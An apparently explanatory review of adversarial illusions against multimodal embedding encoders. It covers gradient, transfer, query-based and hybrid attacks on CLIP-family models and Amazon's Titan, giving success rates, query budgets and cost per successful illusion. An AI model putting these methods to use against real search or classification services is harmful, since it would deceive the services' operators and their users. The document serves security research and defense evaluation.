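# Transfer of cross-modal adversarial illusions to unseen and proprietary embedding models

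## Joint embeddings, illusions and what an attacker can access

A cross-modal adversarial illusion is an image or sound altered so slightly that people notice no change of content, while a machine learning model places it next to a text or other input of the attacker's choosing. The model is an encoder, which turns an input into an embedding, a vector of several hundred or a thousand numbers. Search engines, classifiers and image generators then work on the embedding instead of the input. Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023) named these attacks in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* and ran them first on open encoders, whose parameters they could read. Many commercial encoders are available only as a paid online service, which attackers cannot inspect, so much of the threat to them depends on whether illusions made on open encoders also work on them.

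### Joint embedding spaces

Much of this work builds on CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) presented in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text. Both produce vectors of the same length, so an image and a sentence become points in one joint embedding space. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Researchers call the cosine between two inputs' embeddings their alignment, which is unrelated to the alignment of AI with human intentions.

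Suppose embeddings had two numbers instead of a thousand. A photo of a dog has the embedding (0.6, 0.8), the text "A photo of a dog" has (0.8, 0.6), and "A photo of a teapot" has (0.8, −0.6). All three vectors have length 1, so the cosine is just the sum of the products: 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 for the dog text and 0.48 − 0.48 = 0 for the teapot text. Zero-shot classification picks the label text with the highest cosine, here the dog. It needs only a list of label texts, so nobody has to train a classifier on dogs and teapots. The best model of Radford and colleagues used this method to label 76.2% of images correctly on ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, without using any of its labelled training examples. If an attacker shifts the photo's embedding to (0.96, −0.28), its cosine with the teapot text rises to about 0.94, its cosine with the dog text drops to 0.60, and the label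 becomes "teapot".

The space gets its structure from contrastive training. Radford and colleagues trained the two encoders together on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. At each step the encoders embed a batch of N pairs (32,768 in their case), and the training procedure adjusts the weights to raise the N cosines of the true pairs and lower those of all the false ones. If a_ij is the cosine between image i and text j, the loss for image i is

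−log [ exp(a_ii/τ) / Σ_j exp(a_ij/τ) ]

and a matching term covers the texts. The temperature τ sets how sharply the loss reacts to small differences. Adding the same amount to every cosine leaves this loss unchanged, so only the lead of the true text over its rivals counts. At τ = 0.01, roughly where CLIP's training ends up, a lead of 0.2 over a rival text translates into odds of e²⁰ to 1, nearly half a billion.

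True pairs can therefore stay quite far apart, and in practice they do. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that CLIP-style models keep images and texts in separate regions of the shared space, a separation they named the modality gap. They attributed it to random initialisation, which starts the two encoders in different narrow cones, and contrastive training, which keeps them separate. In *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) made a good case that the loss alone is sufficient. They gave two image encoders identical starting weights and fed them differently distorted views of the same handwritten digits. At low temperature, the two sets of embeddings still separated almost at once. Whatever the cause, an adversarial input needs only modest similarity to its target to be as close as a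 truly related input.

### The illusion objective

The attacker starts with an image x and a target text y and looks for a perturbation δ, a small change to each pixel, that solves

minimise 1 − cos(E_image(x + δ), E_text(y)), with every entry of δ between −ε and ε

where E_image and E_text are the two encoders. The perturbation bound ε keeps the change inconspicuous. At ε = 16/255, the value Zhang and colleagues treat as standard, a colour value on the usual scale from 0 to 255 may move by at most 16. For sounds the objective is the same, with a bound in the units of the audio signal.

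The standard solver is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) promoted in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* as the strongest attack that uses only gradients. The attacker runs the image through the encoder and computes the gradient of the loss, which gives for every colour value the direction in which a small change would lower the loss. Each value then moves one small fixed step α in its direction. Any value that has strayed more than ε from the original goes back to the limit, and the cycle repeats:

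x_(t+1) = Π[ x_t − α · sign(gradient of the loss at x_t) ]

where Π stands for that cutting back. (Mądry and colleagues write a plus sign, because their attacker wants a classifier's loss to go up.) No single step does much, but a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 adjustable values, and small shifts that all push the embedding the same way add up.

These attacks take little computation. Zhang and colleagues ran 7,500 steps for their main results, but Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2024) note in the artifact appendix to *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* that fewer than 50 are enough to fool most models, and that a single NVIDIA 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card, can run the attacks.

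### What full access achieves

The main experiments used two encoders, ImageBind and AudioCLIP, both open models that embed images, text and sounds in one space. Zhang and colleagues drew 100 ImageNet images and paired each with the text of a random incorrect label as its target. They counted an illusion as successful if zero-shot classification returned the target label.

| Perturbation bound | ImageBind, top label | ImageBind, alignment | AudioCLIP, top label | AudioCLIP, alignment |
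|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, image with its true label | 67% | 0.29 | 27% | 0.14 |
| None, image with the target label | 0% | 0.09 | 1% | 0.07 |
| 1/255 | 93% | 0.57 | 90% | 0.36 |
| 4/255 | 100% | 0.87 | 100% | 0.65 |
| 8/255 | 100% | 0.92 | 100% | 0.73 |
| 16/255 | 100% | 0.96 | 100% | 0.78 |
| 32/255 | 100% | 0.97 | 100% | 0.81 |

With a perturbation of 16/255, every illusion succeeded on both encoders, with adversarial alignments of 0.96 and 0.78. Real images aligned with their own labels at 0.29 and 0.14, so the illusions were far closer to the target text than a real image of the target would be. A perturbation of 1/255 was enough for nine images in ten. From 4/255 upwards, the success rate stays at 100% while alignment keeps rising, so illusions with the same success rate can differ a lot in how close they are to the target.

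Audio attacks gave similar results once the bound was loose enough. ImageBind was trained on pairs of sounds and images and pairs of text and images, but not on pairs of sounds and text. Even so, 100% of audio illusions against it reached their target label at a bound of 0.05. At 0.005, only 13% did, compared with 93% for AudioCLIP. Thermal images were harder to attack, and alignment on ImageBind reached only 0.42 at a bound of 16/255. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this is partly because a thermal image has one channel and a colour image has three, so the attacker has fewer values to adjust.

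All these figures come from undefended encoders. When Zhang and colleagues compressed each illusion as a JPEG before encoding it, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 5% on ImageBind and to 27% on AudioCLIP. They then included an approximation of JPEG compression in the optimisation, and success against the same defence rose to 88% and 94%. *Breaking the Illusion* (Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues, 2025) proposed a heavier filter, in which a generative model such as a variational autoencoder reconstructs the input several times from a compressed representation and the system takes a consensus over the results. This brought success on ImageBind close to zero. JPEG compression had worked nearly as well on ImageBind before the attack was adapted to it, which is a reason for some caution about any filter that an attacker can copy.

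### Four levels of access

Everything so far assumes *white-box* access, meaning the attacker has the target encoder's architecture and weights and can compute gradients through it. But the attacker doesn't need to know what the embedding is for, because they aim the illusion at a point in the embedding space, and the error passes to any downstream classifier or generator.

In a *transfer* attack, the attacker has no access to the target encoder, perhaps because it is proprietary or its owner charges too much per query. The attacker computes the illusion on surrogates, open encoders that stand in for the target, and submits the finished file unchanged. The target's operator therefore can't detect the attack before the file arrives. With an ensemble of K surrogates, the loss is the average of the K separate losses, in the hope that a perturbation that works on several encoders exploits something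 they share with the target.

In a *query-based* attack, the attacker has no surrogate but can send inputs to the target encoder and read the embeddings it returns. Without gradients, the attacker searches by trial and error, changing part of the image at random, requesting the new embedding, and keeping the change if it helped. This often takes thousands of queries per image, and whoever runs the service can see them.

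The *hybrid* attack starts such a search from an illusion made on surrogates. A transferred illusion that misses its target may still be closer to it than the original image, which leaves the search a shorter distance to cover. Zhang and colleagues consider this the realistic setting for a commercial service, and they used the hybrid attack to reach 42% on Amazon's Titan encoder.

### Where ImageBind and AudioCLIP come from

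How well a surrogate stands in for a target depends on their similarity, and one source of similarity is lineage, the pretrained model each encoder descends from. Radford and colleagues released CLIP with two kinds of image encoder. A Vision Transformer (ViT), introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), cuts an image into patches and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. A ResNet, which *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2016) analyses, is a deep stack of units, each adding its output to its input through a skip connection.

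ImageBind belongs to the ViT side. Girdhar, El-Nouby and colleagues (*ImageBind*, 2023) took a large ViT image encoder and its text encoder from OpenCLIP, a family of openly released CLIP models, and froze both. They then trained only the encoders for sound, depth, thermal images and motion-sensor data, matching their outputs to the frozen image embeddings, so every modality maps into OpenCLIP's existing embedding space. They report that ImageBind gives the same zero-shot results on images and texts as the original OpenCLIP model. Its image and text encoders would therefore hardly be unseen to an attacker who happened to choose that model as a surrogate.

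AudioCLIP is built from the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, and it moved further from the original. Guzhov, Raue and colleagues (2021), in *AudioCLIP*, first trained a sound encoder against frozen image and text encoders, then fine-tuned all three together on AudioSet, a large collection of sounds and frames from YouTube videos. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 40.5% after the first stage and 21.8% after the second, so the joint training had clearly shifted the image and text embeddings away from CLIP's. Both checkpoints are public, and Zhang and colleagues used the first-stage one, which is still close to CLIP, for their transfer experiments.

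### How researchers count success

An *untargeted* attack succeeds if the encoder's output is wrong in any way, while a *targeted* attack, such as an illusion, must produce the specific error the attacker chose. A random guess among ImageNet's 1,000 labels would hit the target once in a thousand tries, so even a modest success rate is meaningful. The thermal experiment had only two labels, "person" and "street", so any mistake produced the target label. ImageBind mislabelled 32% of those images before they were altered, so the 39% success rate at 1/255 shows barely any effect from the attack.

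Most of the rates above are top-1 label rates: the target text has to beat every other label on a fixed list. That can be an easy test, since organic alignment is low and the competing labels are mostly irrelevant to the image. Generation asks for more. When Zhang and colleagues fed ImageBind illusions to an image generator, a separate classifier recognised the target in 64% of the generated pictures, although zero-shot classification had succeeded every time. (The generator was poor to begin with, and managed only 42% on unaltered images.)

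Retrieval studies report R@k instead, the share of queries for which an injected item appears among the first k results. If an attacker plants one image in a database and it appears in the first ten results for 300 of 1,000 queries, its R@10 is 30%. R@k is not directly comparable with a top-1 label rate, because it depends on how many different queries a single image has to match and on the rest of the database, where genuine matches compete for the same places.

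An attack tests transfer only if the target encoder was not among the surrogates. If it was, the attacker had access to its gradients and the result is white-box. Published averages can combine the two cases. The 97.5% transfer rate in the conference slides by Zhang, Jha and colleagues for *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* matches the mean over four encoders, two of which were the surrogates.

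Sample size is the last difficulty. Zhang and colleagues used 100 images per experiment, and 50 for Titan. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the usual textbook formula gives error bars that are too narrow at such sizes, and that have zero width when every trial succeeds or every trial fails. They write about language model tests, but the arithmetic applies to any success rate. The Wilson interval, one of the methods they recommend, runs from 96% to 100% for 100 successes in 100 trials, from zero to about 4% for no successes in 100, and from 29% to 56% for 21 successes in 50, the 42% on Titan. These intervals account only for chance in which images were drawn. A hundred images on one encoder give a fair estimate for that encoder, but for a claim about encoders in general, the sample is the few encoders tested.

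## From OpenCLIP to ImageBind and AudioCLIP

Zhang and colleagues tested transfer among ImageBind, AudioCLIP, and two OpenCLIP models, one with a Vision Transformer (ViT) image encoder and one with a ResNet-50 (RN50). They made illusions on each of the four encoders and fed them to the other three. They used the same 100 ImageNet images, random target labels and test of success as in the white-box experiments, and set the perturbation bound to 16/255.

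The optimisation ran for 300 steps instead of 7,500. In their artifact appendix, Zhang and colleagues recommend stopping there for the best transfer, probably to avoid overfitting, which is why they say they stopped at 200 steps in their JPEG tests. With more steps, an illusion gets closer to its target on the surrogate, but increasingly through quirks of that one network. They don't report how transfer varies with the number of steps, so an attacker who can't try illusions on the target encoder would have to guess where to stop.

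| Illusions made on | OpenCLIP-ViT | ImageBind | OpenCLIP-RN50 | AudioCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP-ViT | – | 100% | 0% | 1% |
| ImageBind | 100% | – | 0% | 0% |
| OpenCLIP-RN50 | 0% | 0% | – | 88% |
| AudioCLIP | 0% | 0% | 92% | – |
| Both OpenCLIP encoders | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% |

With a single surrogate, illusions transfer either almost always or almost never. They transfer between ImageBind and OpenCLIP-ViT without loss, and between AudioCLIP and OpenCLIP-RN50 with little loss. The difference between 88% and 92% is well within chance for 100 images. The other eight pairings produced one success in 800 attempts, and even that may not be due to the attack, since AudioCLIP gave 1% of unaltered images their target label in the white-box baseline.

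Zhang and colleagues conclude that illusions transfer well within an architecture but not across architectures. Their results are also consistent with illusions transferring well only within a lineage. The two ViT encoders share a lineage, as do the two ResNets, so architecture and lineage coincide in every comparison. Separating them would require two ViTs trained from scratch by different teams, which the experiment doesn't include.

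### One perturbation for two lineages

The bottom row of the matrix comes from an ensemble. For K surrogates, the attacker minimises

L(δ) = Σ_k λ_k · [1 − cos(E_image,k(x + δ), E_text,k(y))], with λ_k = 1/K

where E_image,k and E_text,k are the encoders of surrogate k. Here K is 2, so each OpenCLIP model has a weight of one half. Each surrogate embeds the target text with its own text encoder, so the two embedding spaces don't have to correspond in any way. All they share is the altered image and the target text.

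Weighting the surrogates equally doesn't guarantee equal success on both. Cosines of 0.9 and 0.1 give the same loss as two cosines of 0.5, so a perturbation could succeed on one surrogate and fail on the other. In this experiment, however, the illusions fooled both surrogates every time.

Fooling two known encoders at once is not much harder than fooling one, partly because of how the solver works. Zhang and colleagues use a variant of projected gradient descent that switches surrogates from step to step. In the basic version, only the sign of the gradient counts, so a colour value for which the two encoders' gradients have opposite signs goes up at one step and down at the next, ending up roughly where it began. Values for which the signs match keep moving. Even two unrelated sets of signs would match about half the time, which leaves some 75,000 useful values in a 224 by 224 pixel image.

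The ensemble's illusions succeeded 100% of the time on ImageBind and 90% on AudioCLIP (95% interval about 83% to 94%). Neither figure is a real improvement on the best single surrogate, since OpenCLIP-ViT alone reached 100% on ImageBind and OpenCLIP-RN50 alone reached 88% on AudioCLIP. The ensemble's advantage is that one file works on both targets, so the attacker no longer needs to know which of the two lineages the target belongs to.

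Two of the row's four columns are the surrogates themselves, and each of the other two models is closely related to one of the surrogates, so the row should not be read as four successful transfers. The usual check is to leave out the related surrogate, and with only two surrogates, the matrix already includes those results. Without the ResNet, the ensemble is just OpenCLIP-ViT, which scored 1% on AudioCLIP. Without the ViT, it is OpenCLIP-RN50, which scored 0% on ImageBind. Larger ensembles could do better on encoders they don't include. Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) later studied transfer with adversarial hubs, inputs that match many queries at once, in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, and others have used up to 64 surrogates.

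Zhang and colleagues take the ensemble result as a sign that universal illusions, which would work across embedding spaces in general, may be possible. The result is weak support for this because it covers only two model lineages, both in the ensemble.

The matrix also gives no alignments, so it doesn't show how close the transferred illusions came to their targets. The conference slides by Zhang and colleagues give one example, an image aligned with the text "Centipede", which reached 0.68 on ImageBind and 0.29 on AudioCLIP. Both values are about twice the organic alignment on those encoders but well below the white-box averages of 0.96 and 0.78. If this example is typical, transferred illusions are easily strong enough for classification but may be too weak for image generation, which Zhang and colleagues didn't test with them.

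### Relatives or copies

Some of the high rates may not reflect transfer. According to Girdhar and colleagues, ImageBind's frozen OpenCLIP encoders come from the ViT-H model, whose image encoder has 630 million parameters. Zhang and colleagues describe their surrogate only as the ViT version of OpenCLIP, which could mean any of several model sizes. If they used ViT-H with the same weights, the surrogate and the target were the same network for images and texts, and the 100% is a white-box result. That would explain the perfect scores in both directions, though a different but closely related ViT might also get them on 100 images.

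The ResNet pair may also share weights. The AudioCLIP checkpoint in the matrix dates from before Guzhov and colleagues changed CLIP's image and text encoders, so it should still contain CLIP's original ResNet-50. The notes that accompany AudioCLIP's code, *Extending CLIP to Image, Text and Audio*, recommend this checkpoint to people who need sound embeddings compatible with the original CLIP. The name OpenCLIP-RN50 doesn't show whether the surrogate had the same weights, because OpenCLIP's *Loading models* lists both OpenAI's weights for this architecture and another set named after the photo collection YFCC15M.

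The same ensemble illusions fooled OpenCLIP-RN50 100 times out of 100 and AudioCLIP 90 times, so the two ResNets or their inputs must have differed. The networks may have different weights, or the two programs may resize and normalise images slightly differently.

It makes no difference to an attacker whether an attack succeeds because the target encoder is related to the surrogate or because it is a copy. Many systems build on open encoders, and an attacker who guesses the right one effectively has white-box access. But the four cells with high success rates provide little evidence about encoders that different teams trained separately. In the eight cells that tested unrelated encoders, the success rate was 0% or 1%.

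### The AudioCLIP checkpoint

The matrix includes only a partially trained version of AudioCLIP. Zhang and colleagues also tried the final checkpoint, but the illusions did not transfer to it. They report this in one sentence, without a success rate.

The two checkpoints differ in whether Guzhov and colleagues jointly fine-tuned the encoders on AudioSet's roughly 1.8 million clips. Each training example combined a clip's sound, a frame from its video and the names of its sound classes, drawn from AudioSet's 527. The encoders adapted to these frames and class names, which are quite unlike the captioned web images that CLIP learned from. Mean average precision, a ranking score, rose from 8.9% to 14.8% for recognising AudioSet classes from frames, while accuracy on ImageNet fell by nearly half.

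Fine-tuning did not make the encoder harder to fool for an attacker who has its weights, though. It only moved the embeddings far enough that illusions made on the original CLIP no longer hit their targets. AudioCLIP's high white-box rates seem to come from the final, fine-tuned checkpoint. The artifact appendix assigns the partial checkpoint to transfer attacks, and the 27% accuracy that Zhang and colleagues measured on unaltered images is closer to the final model's 21.8% than to the partial model's 40.5%.

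Fine-tuning can therefore hinder transferred illusions by accident. A company that adapts an open CLIP model to its own data might get some protection this way, whereas ImageBind keeps its encoders frozen, so illusions that work on OpenCLIP also work on it. Girdhar and colleagues used pretrained encoders to make experiments easier, and Guzhov and colleagues retrained theirs to suit AudioSet, so neither team made its choice for security reasons.

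It is unclear how reliable this barrier is, because the evidence comes from one extensive fine-tuning run on one model. The encoder lost much of its general ability in that run. Most companies would want to keep that ability, and lighter fine-tuning that preserves it may also preserve the illusions. An attacker who can guess what the tuning data looked like could also fine-tune a surrogate in the same way, which Zhang and colleagues did not try.

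The choice of checkpoint also matters for interpreting other AudioCLIP results, because transfer rates on the partial checkpoint are weak evidence about the finished model. In their work on hubs, Zhang and colleagues again used the partial checkpoint for tasks with images, since it performs better on them.

### A rerun with different results

Zhifang Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on the same four encoders in *Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models*, with a tighter bound of 8/255 and a standard setting of 100 steps. Their tests are also stricter about the target text. Tingwei Zhang and colleagues optimised and tested with the same wording, "A photo of a" followed by the label. Zhifang Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the target category but not the exact words the system uses.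 An illusion aimed at "A photo of an elephant" may fail if the system's label is "A huge elephant".

Their remedy, which they call the Proxy Targeted Attack, aims at several descriptions y_1 to y_N of the same concept:

L(δ) = 1 − (1/N) · Σ_j cos(E_image(x + δ), E_text(y_j))

This has the same form as the ensemble loss but averages over texts instead of encoders. For classification, they use ten descriptions. A second term keeps the embedding close to those of ordinary images, and they switch it off when there is no detector to evade. In each cell below, the first figure is for standard illusions and the second is for the proxy attack.

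| Made on | OpenCLIP-ViT | ImageBind | OpenCLIP-RN50 | AudioCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP-ViT | – | 30% / 31% | 31% / 39% | 35% / 42% |
| ImageBind | 29% / 39% | – | 29% / 42% | 33% / 41% |
| OpenCLIP-RN50 | 26% / 35% | 28% / 37% | – | 31% / 44% |
| AudioCLIP | 25% / 38% | 28% / 38% | 32% / 41% | – |

These figures are hard to reconcile with the original matrix. Standard illusions score between 25% and 35% on every pair, and related encoders no longer have an advantage. OpenCLIP-ViT to ImageBind falls from 100% to 30%, while OpenCLIP-RN50 to ImageBind, which failed completely before, rises to 28% even though the bound is half as large.

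The drop in transfer between related models may come from the choice of checkpoints. Zhifang Zhang and colleagues' standard illusions reached 77% on ImageNet when they had full access to ImageBind and used the same perturbation bound. If their OpenCLIP-ViT had been ImageBind's own encoder, the transfer rate should have been near 77%, so they probably used a different ViT. They don't specify the AudioCLIP checkpoint either, and if they used the fully trained one, that would explain the low rates between the two ResNets.

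Neither explanation accounts for the rise among unrelated encoders. Rates this similar across surrogates would make sense if most of the successes came from a baseline shared by all the pairs. A short list of labels would create such a baseline, since a random guess among four labels hits the target a quarter of the time. Zhifang Zhang and colleagues report neither the number of labels in this test nor how often unaltered images received the target label. Without those figures, we can't tell how much of the 25% to 35% is due to the attack, so these rates don't refute the original zeros.

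The comparison between the two attacks is more informative, because any baseline applies to both. The proxy attack did better on all twelve pairs and raised the average from about 30% to 39%. Aiming at a concept instead of one sentence seems to help an illusion transfer to other encoders, although this experiment can't separate that benefit from better tolerance of unfamiliar wording.

### Sounds

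Both matrices cover only images. Tingwei Zhang and colleagues attacked the sound encoders of ImageBind and AudioCLIP with full access, but didn't test illusions made on one against the other. Zhifang Zhang and colleagues also made sound attacks, and tested each one only on the encoder it was made for.

There are reasons to expect less transfer with sounds than with images. ImageBind turns two-second clips into mel-spectrograms, pictures of how loud each frequency band is over time, and processes them with a ViT. AudioCLIP's sound encoder, ESResNeXt, is based on a convolutional image network and learns its own conversion from waveform to frequencies. Both models were trained on AudioSet, but they share no pretrained sound model. In the original matrix, almost no illusions transferred between image encoders that differed this much.

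Tingwei Zhang and colleagues altered the spectrogram when attacking ImageBind and the waveform when attacking AudioCLIP. To use an altered spectrogram against AudioCLIP, an attacker would have to convert it back into playable sound, which might destroy some of the perturbation. The perturbation bounds are also in different units, so a bound of 0.05 does not represent the same disturbance for both encoders.

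Sound illusions can fail even on the encoder they were made for. At a bound of 0.01 on AudioSet, Tingwei Zhang and colleagues reached the target label 67% of the time on ImageBind and 98% on AudioCLIP. With the same nominal bound but their own protocol, Zhifang Zhang and colleagues got 9% and 4% from standard illusions, and the proxy attack added at most about a percentage point. On XmediaNet, another multimedia dataset, both of their attacks succeeded every time in sound classification. Because white-box results vary so much between datasets, a transfer rate measured on one sound dataset would be a poor guide to the rate on another.

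## Searching by query, and the attack on Amazon's Titan embedding

In the original experiments, illusions made on one CLIP lineage almost never fooled encoders from the other, and outsiders often can't tell which lineage a company's encoder belongs to. But a company that sells embeddings will embed any customer's image for a fraction of a cent. An attacker can therefore change an image slightly, buy an embedding of the result and check whether the embedding has moved towards the target. Tingwei Zhang and colleagues tried this on ImageBind, AudioCLIP and Titan Multimodal Embeddings, an encoder for images and text that Amazon sells through AWS. On Titan they also ran the hybrid attack, which starts the search from an illusion made on OpenCLIP.

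### Searching with random squares

The search is an adaptation of Square Attack, which Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Square Attack* as a way to fool image classifiers without gradients. The attacker first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, moving each stripe's colour values up or down by the full ε. Every later step has the same form:

1. Pick a square at a random position.
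2. In each colour channel, set the whole square to either +ε or −ε from the original image, at random.
3. Send the altered image to the encoder and compute a score from the embedding that comes back.
4. Keep the square if the score improved. Otherwise return to the previous image.

The squares start large and shrink on a fixed schedule, so the early steps make coarse changes and the later ones refine them. Nearly every colour value stays at the edge of the perturbation bound, because smaller changes would use up queries without moving the embedding much.

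Each query shows only whether a single random square helped, so it yields far less information than a gradient, which gives the useful direction for every colour value at once. The search also discards much of the information in each response by reducing a vector of perhaps a thousand numbers to one score. With more effort, an attacker could use the full vectors to train a copy of the encoder.

### What counts as an improvement

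A high cosine with the target text doesn't guarantee the target label, because the image may be even closer to another label. Zhang and colleagues therefore reward closeness to the target and penalise closeness to the other labels, which the attacker has to know or guess. As a loss that the attacker minimises, this is

L(δ) = −cos(E_image(x + δ), E_text(y)) + log Σ_j exp[cos(E_image(x + δ), E_text(y_j))]

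where y is the target text and the y_j are the other labels.

Zhang and colleagues print a minus sign before the logarithm in both their 2023 version and their final paper. That would reward the attacker for moving closer to every label, the opposite of what they describe. Suppose a new square raises the target's cosine by 0.01 and all the others by 0.02, so the target falls relative to the others. With a plus sign, the loss rises by 0.01 and the attacker discards the square. With a minus sign, it falls by 0.03 and the attacker keeps it. The targeted loss that Andriushchenko and colleagues use has a plus sign there, so the minus is probably a misprint.

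Even with the right sign, the second term does little to single out the strongest rival label. On ImageBind, an unaltered image has an average cosine of 0.09 with a random wrong label, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A rival at 0.3 gets a weight of e^0.3, only 22% more than a label at 0.1. The logarithm therefore behaves almost like an average over all the other labels, so the attacker mostly increases the target's lead over the average label, but the target has to beat the strongest rival to win the classification. CLIP's training loss divides the cosines by a temperature of about 0.01, which makes the strongest rival dominate. A similar change to the attack might reduce the number of queries, but Zhang and colleagues don't report trying it.

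### Results on the open encoders

The perturbation bound was again 16/255, and the stated limit was 100,000 queries per image. To save queries, Zhang and colleagues stopped each search as soon as the image received the target label, except in one ImageBind run that used the full allowance for every image.

| Encoder and attack | Organic alignment | Alignment of illusions | Target label on top | Average queries |
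|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind, search | 0.29 | 0.26 | 98% | 18,942 |
| ImageBind, search without early stopping | 0.29 | 0.37 | 98% | 100,000 |
| AudioCLIP, search | 0.14 | 0.17 | 100% | 4,112 |
| Titan, search | 0.47 | 0.40 | 30% | 20,919 |
| Titan, hybrid | 0.47 | 0.42 | 42% | 18,019 |

On the two open encoders, the search succeeded nearly as often as the white-box attack, although the attacker used only the embeddings the encoders returned. The search needed less than a quarter as many queries on AudioCLIP as on ImageBind. Part of the reason may be that the illusions on AudioCLIP needed a smaller increase in alignment with the target. Alignment rose from 0.07 for unaltered images to 0.17 on AudioCLIP, and from 0.09 to 0.26 on ImageBind.

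Architecture may also matter. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose squares with convolutional networks in mind, and AudioCLIP's image encoder is convolutional, while ImageBind's is a Vision Transformer. Their own targeted attack on an ImageNet classifier succeeded on every attempt and took an average of 4,584 queries, close to the AudioCLIP figure. But AudioCLIP and ImageBind differ in too many other ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of architecture.

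### Fooling a generator takes more

Early stopping produces illusions that are only just good enough to be classified as the target. When Zhang and colleagues fed the early-stopped ImageBind illusions to BindDiffusion, the image generator from their white-box tests, a separate classifier never ranked the target first for the generated pictures and placed it in its top five for only 3% of them. With the full 100,000 queries, the average alignment rose from 0.26 to 0.37, and the top-one and top-five rates rose to 38% and 58%. White-box illusions with an alignment of 0.96 had reached 64% and 92%.

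The threshold for generation that these numbers might suggest, somewhere between 0.26 and 0.37, wouldn't apply to real images. Those align with their own labels at only 0.29, and the generator still produced a recognisable picture from 42% of them. This is probably because the generator uses the whole embedding, while the cosine with a text measures only one direction in it. The embedding of a teapot photo lies close to those of other teapot photos. An illusion stopped early is closer to the word "teapot" than to the other labels, but its embedding may otherwise still resemble that of the original dog. An illusion would then need a higher alignment with the text than a real image does to get the same result from a generator.

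Further progress is also slow. The first 19,000 queries or so raised alignment on ImageBind by about 0.17, and the remaining 81,000 raised it by another 0.1, roughly a seventh of the earlier rate. An attacker who wants to control a generator therefore needs about five times as many queries as one who only wants a wrong label, and still fails more than half the time.

### Fifty images on Titan

Titan was a harder target. The plain search succeeded on 15 of 50 images (95% interval 19% to 44%) and the hybrid attack on 21. Zhang and colleagues think the hybrid attack did better because illusions made with OpenCLIP start closer to the target in Titan's embedding space, which makes the search easier.

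The evidence for this is weak. If the starting point made no difference, a gap of six or more successes in either direction would turn up about three times in ten. A 95% interval for the true difference runs from about 7 percentage points in favour of the plain search to about 30 in favour of the hybrid. The final alignments, 0.40 and 0.42, are also close, given standard deviations of 0.07 and 0.06. Zhang and colleagues say they observed the illusions starting closer to their targets, but don't report the starting alignments on Titan, which would be the most direct evidence.

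The comparison could be stronger than this if both attacks used the same 50 images. Suppose the hybrid attack succeeded on all fifteen images where the plain search did, plus six more. Six differences all favoring the same attack would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. But Zhang and colleagues report only the totals. With separate sets of images, each attack would need about 250 images for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 12 points. At Amazon's prices, this larger test would have been affordable, at no more than $6 per image.

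They also report that 3% of the illusions made with OpenCLIP transferred directly to Titan, before the search began. This is the experiment's only test of pure transfer to a commercial encoder. The 3% can't be an exact share of 50 images, since one image is 2% and two are 4%. Perhaps it comes from a set of 100 images, like the one in the transfer experiments, in which case the 95% interval is roughly 1% to 8%. That range is above the rate of random guessing, so a few illusions may well have transferred. However, Zhang and colleagues don't say how often Titan gave unaltered images the target label, so some of the hits may not be due to the attack.

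The direct hits may also explain much of the saving in queries. The hybrid attack averaged 14% fewer queries than the plain search. If two of its 21 successes needed no search and counted as zero queries, the other 19 averaged about 19,900, only 5% fewer than the plain search. The two averages may also cover different images, because the hybrid attack succeeded on more images.

Zhang and colleagues explain in their artifact appendix that they left out the Titan code because running it requires an AWS setup and payment. The released scripts cover only the query attacks on ImageBind and AudioCLIP, so outside researchers can't simply rerun the Titan attack.

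### From labels to search results

AWS's *Amazon Titan Multimodal Embeddings foundation model now generally available in Amazon Bedrock* (2023) presents Titan as a model for search, recommendation and personalisation, not mainly for classification. Customers store the embeddings of their content in a database and match users' queries against them, so an illusion competes with genuine pictures, rather than label texts, to be the closest match.

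That competition may be harder for these illusions. On Titan, real images align with their own labels at 0.47 on average (standard deviation 0.04). The hybrid illusions averaged 0.42, about one standard deviation lower. In a stock photo library with many teapots, a typical illusion aimed at "A photo of a teapot" would rank below most of the real ones. It might still do well for a query with few genuine matches. The 0.42 average probably includes failed attempts, which would pull it down, and an attacker could also keep searching after the label had changed to try to raise the alignment. Zhang and colleagues didn't test retrieval on Titan, so these are only inferences from the alignments.

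Rephrasing the query could also weaken the attack, since Zhifang Zhang and colleagues show that it can make a standard illusion drop sharply in the search results. An early-stopped illusion has only just overtaken its nearest rival for one particular wording, so even a small drop could put it back behind that rival.

### What a successful illusion costs

Zhang and colleagues give Titan's price as $0.00006 per image. At the average number of queries, attacking one image costs $1.26 with the plain search and $1.08 with the hybrid. The cost per successful illusion is higher, because the attacker also pays for failed attempts.

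The averages can't include failures that ran to 100,000 queries. The plain search failed on 70% of the images, and those failures alone would have brought its average to at least 70,000, more than three times the reported 20,919. The averages may cover only successful searches, which is how Andriushchenko and colleagues calculate theirs. If so, the plain search had seven failures of 100,000 queries each for every three successes, and each success cost about $15 with the failures included. The same calculation gives about $9 for the hybrid attack.

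The averages may instead cover all 50 images, if the researchers stopped the Titan searches before their stated limit, perhaps to save money. In that case, the actual limit on Titan can't have been much above 30,000.

| Cost on Titan | Search | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Average per image, as reported | $1.26 | $1.08 |
| Per success, if failures ran to 100,000 queries | $15.26 | $9.37 |
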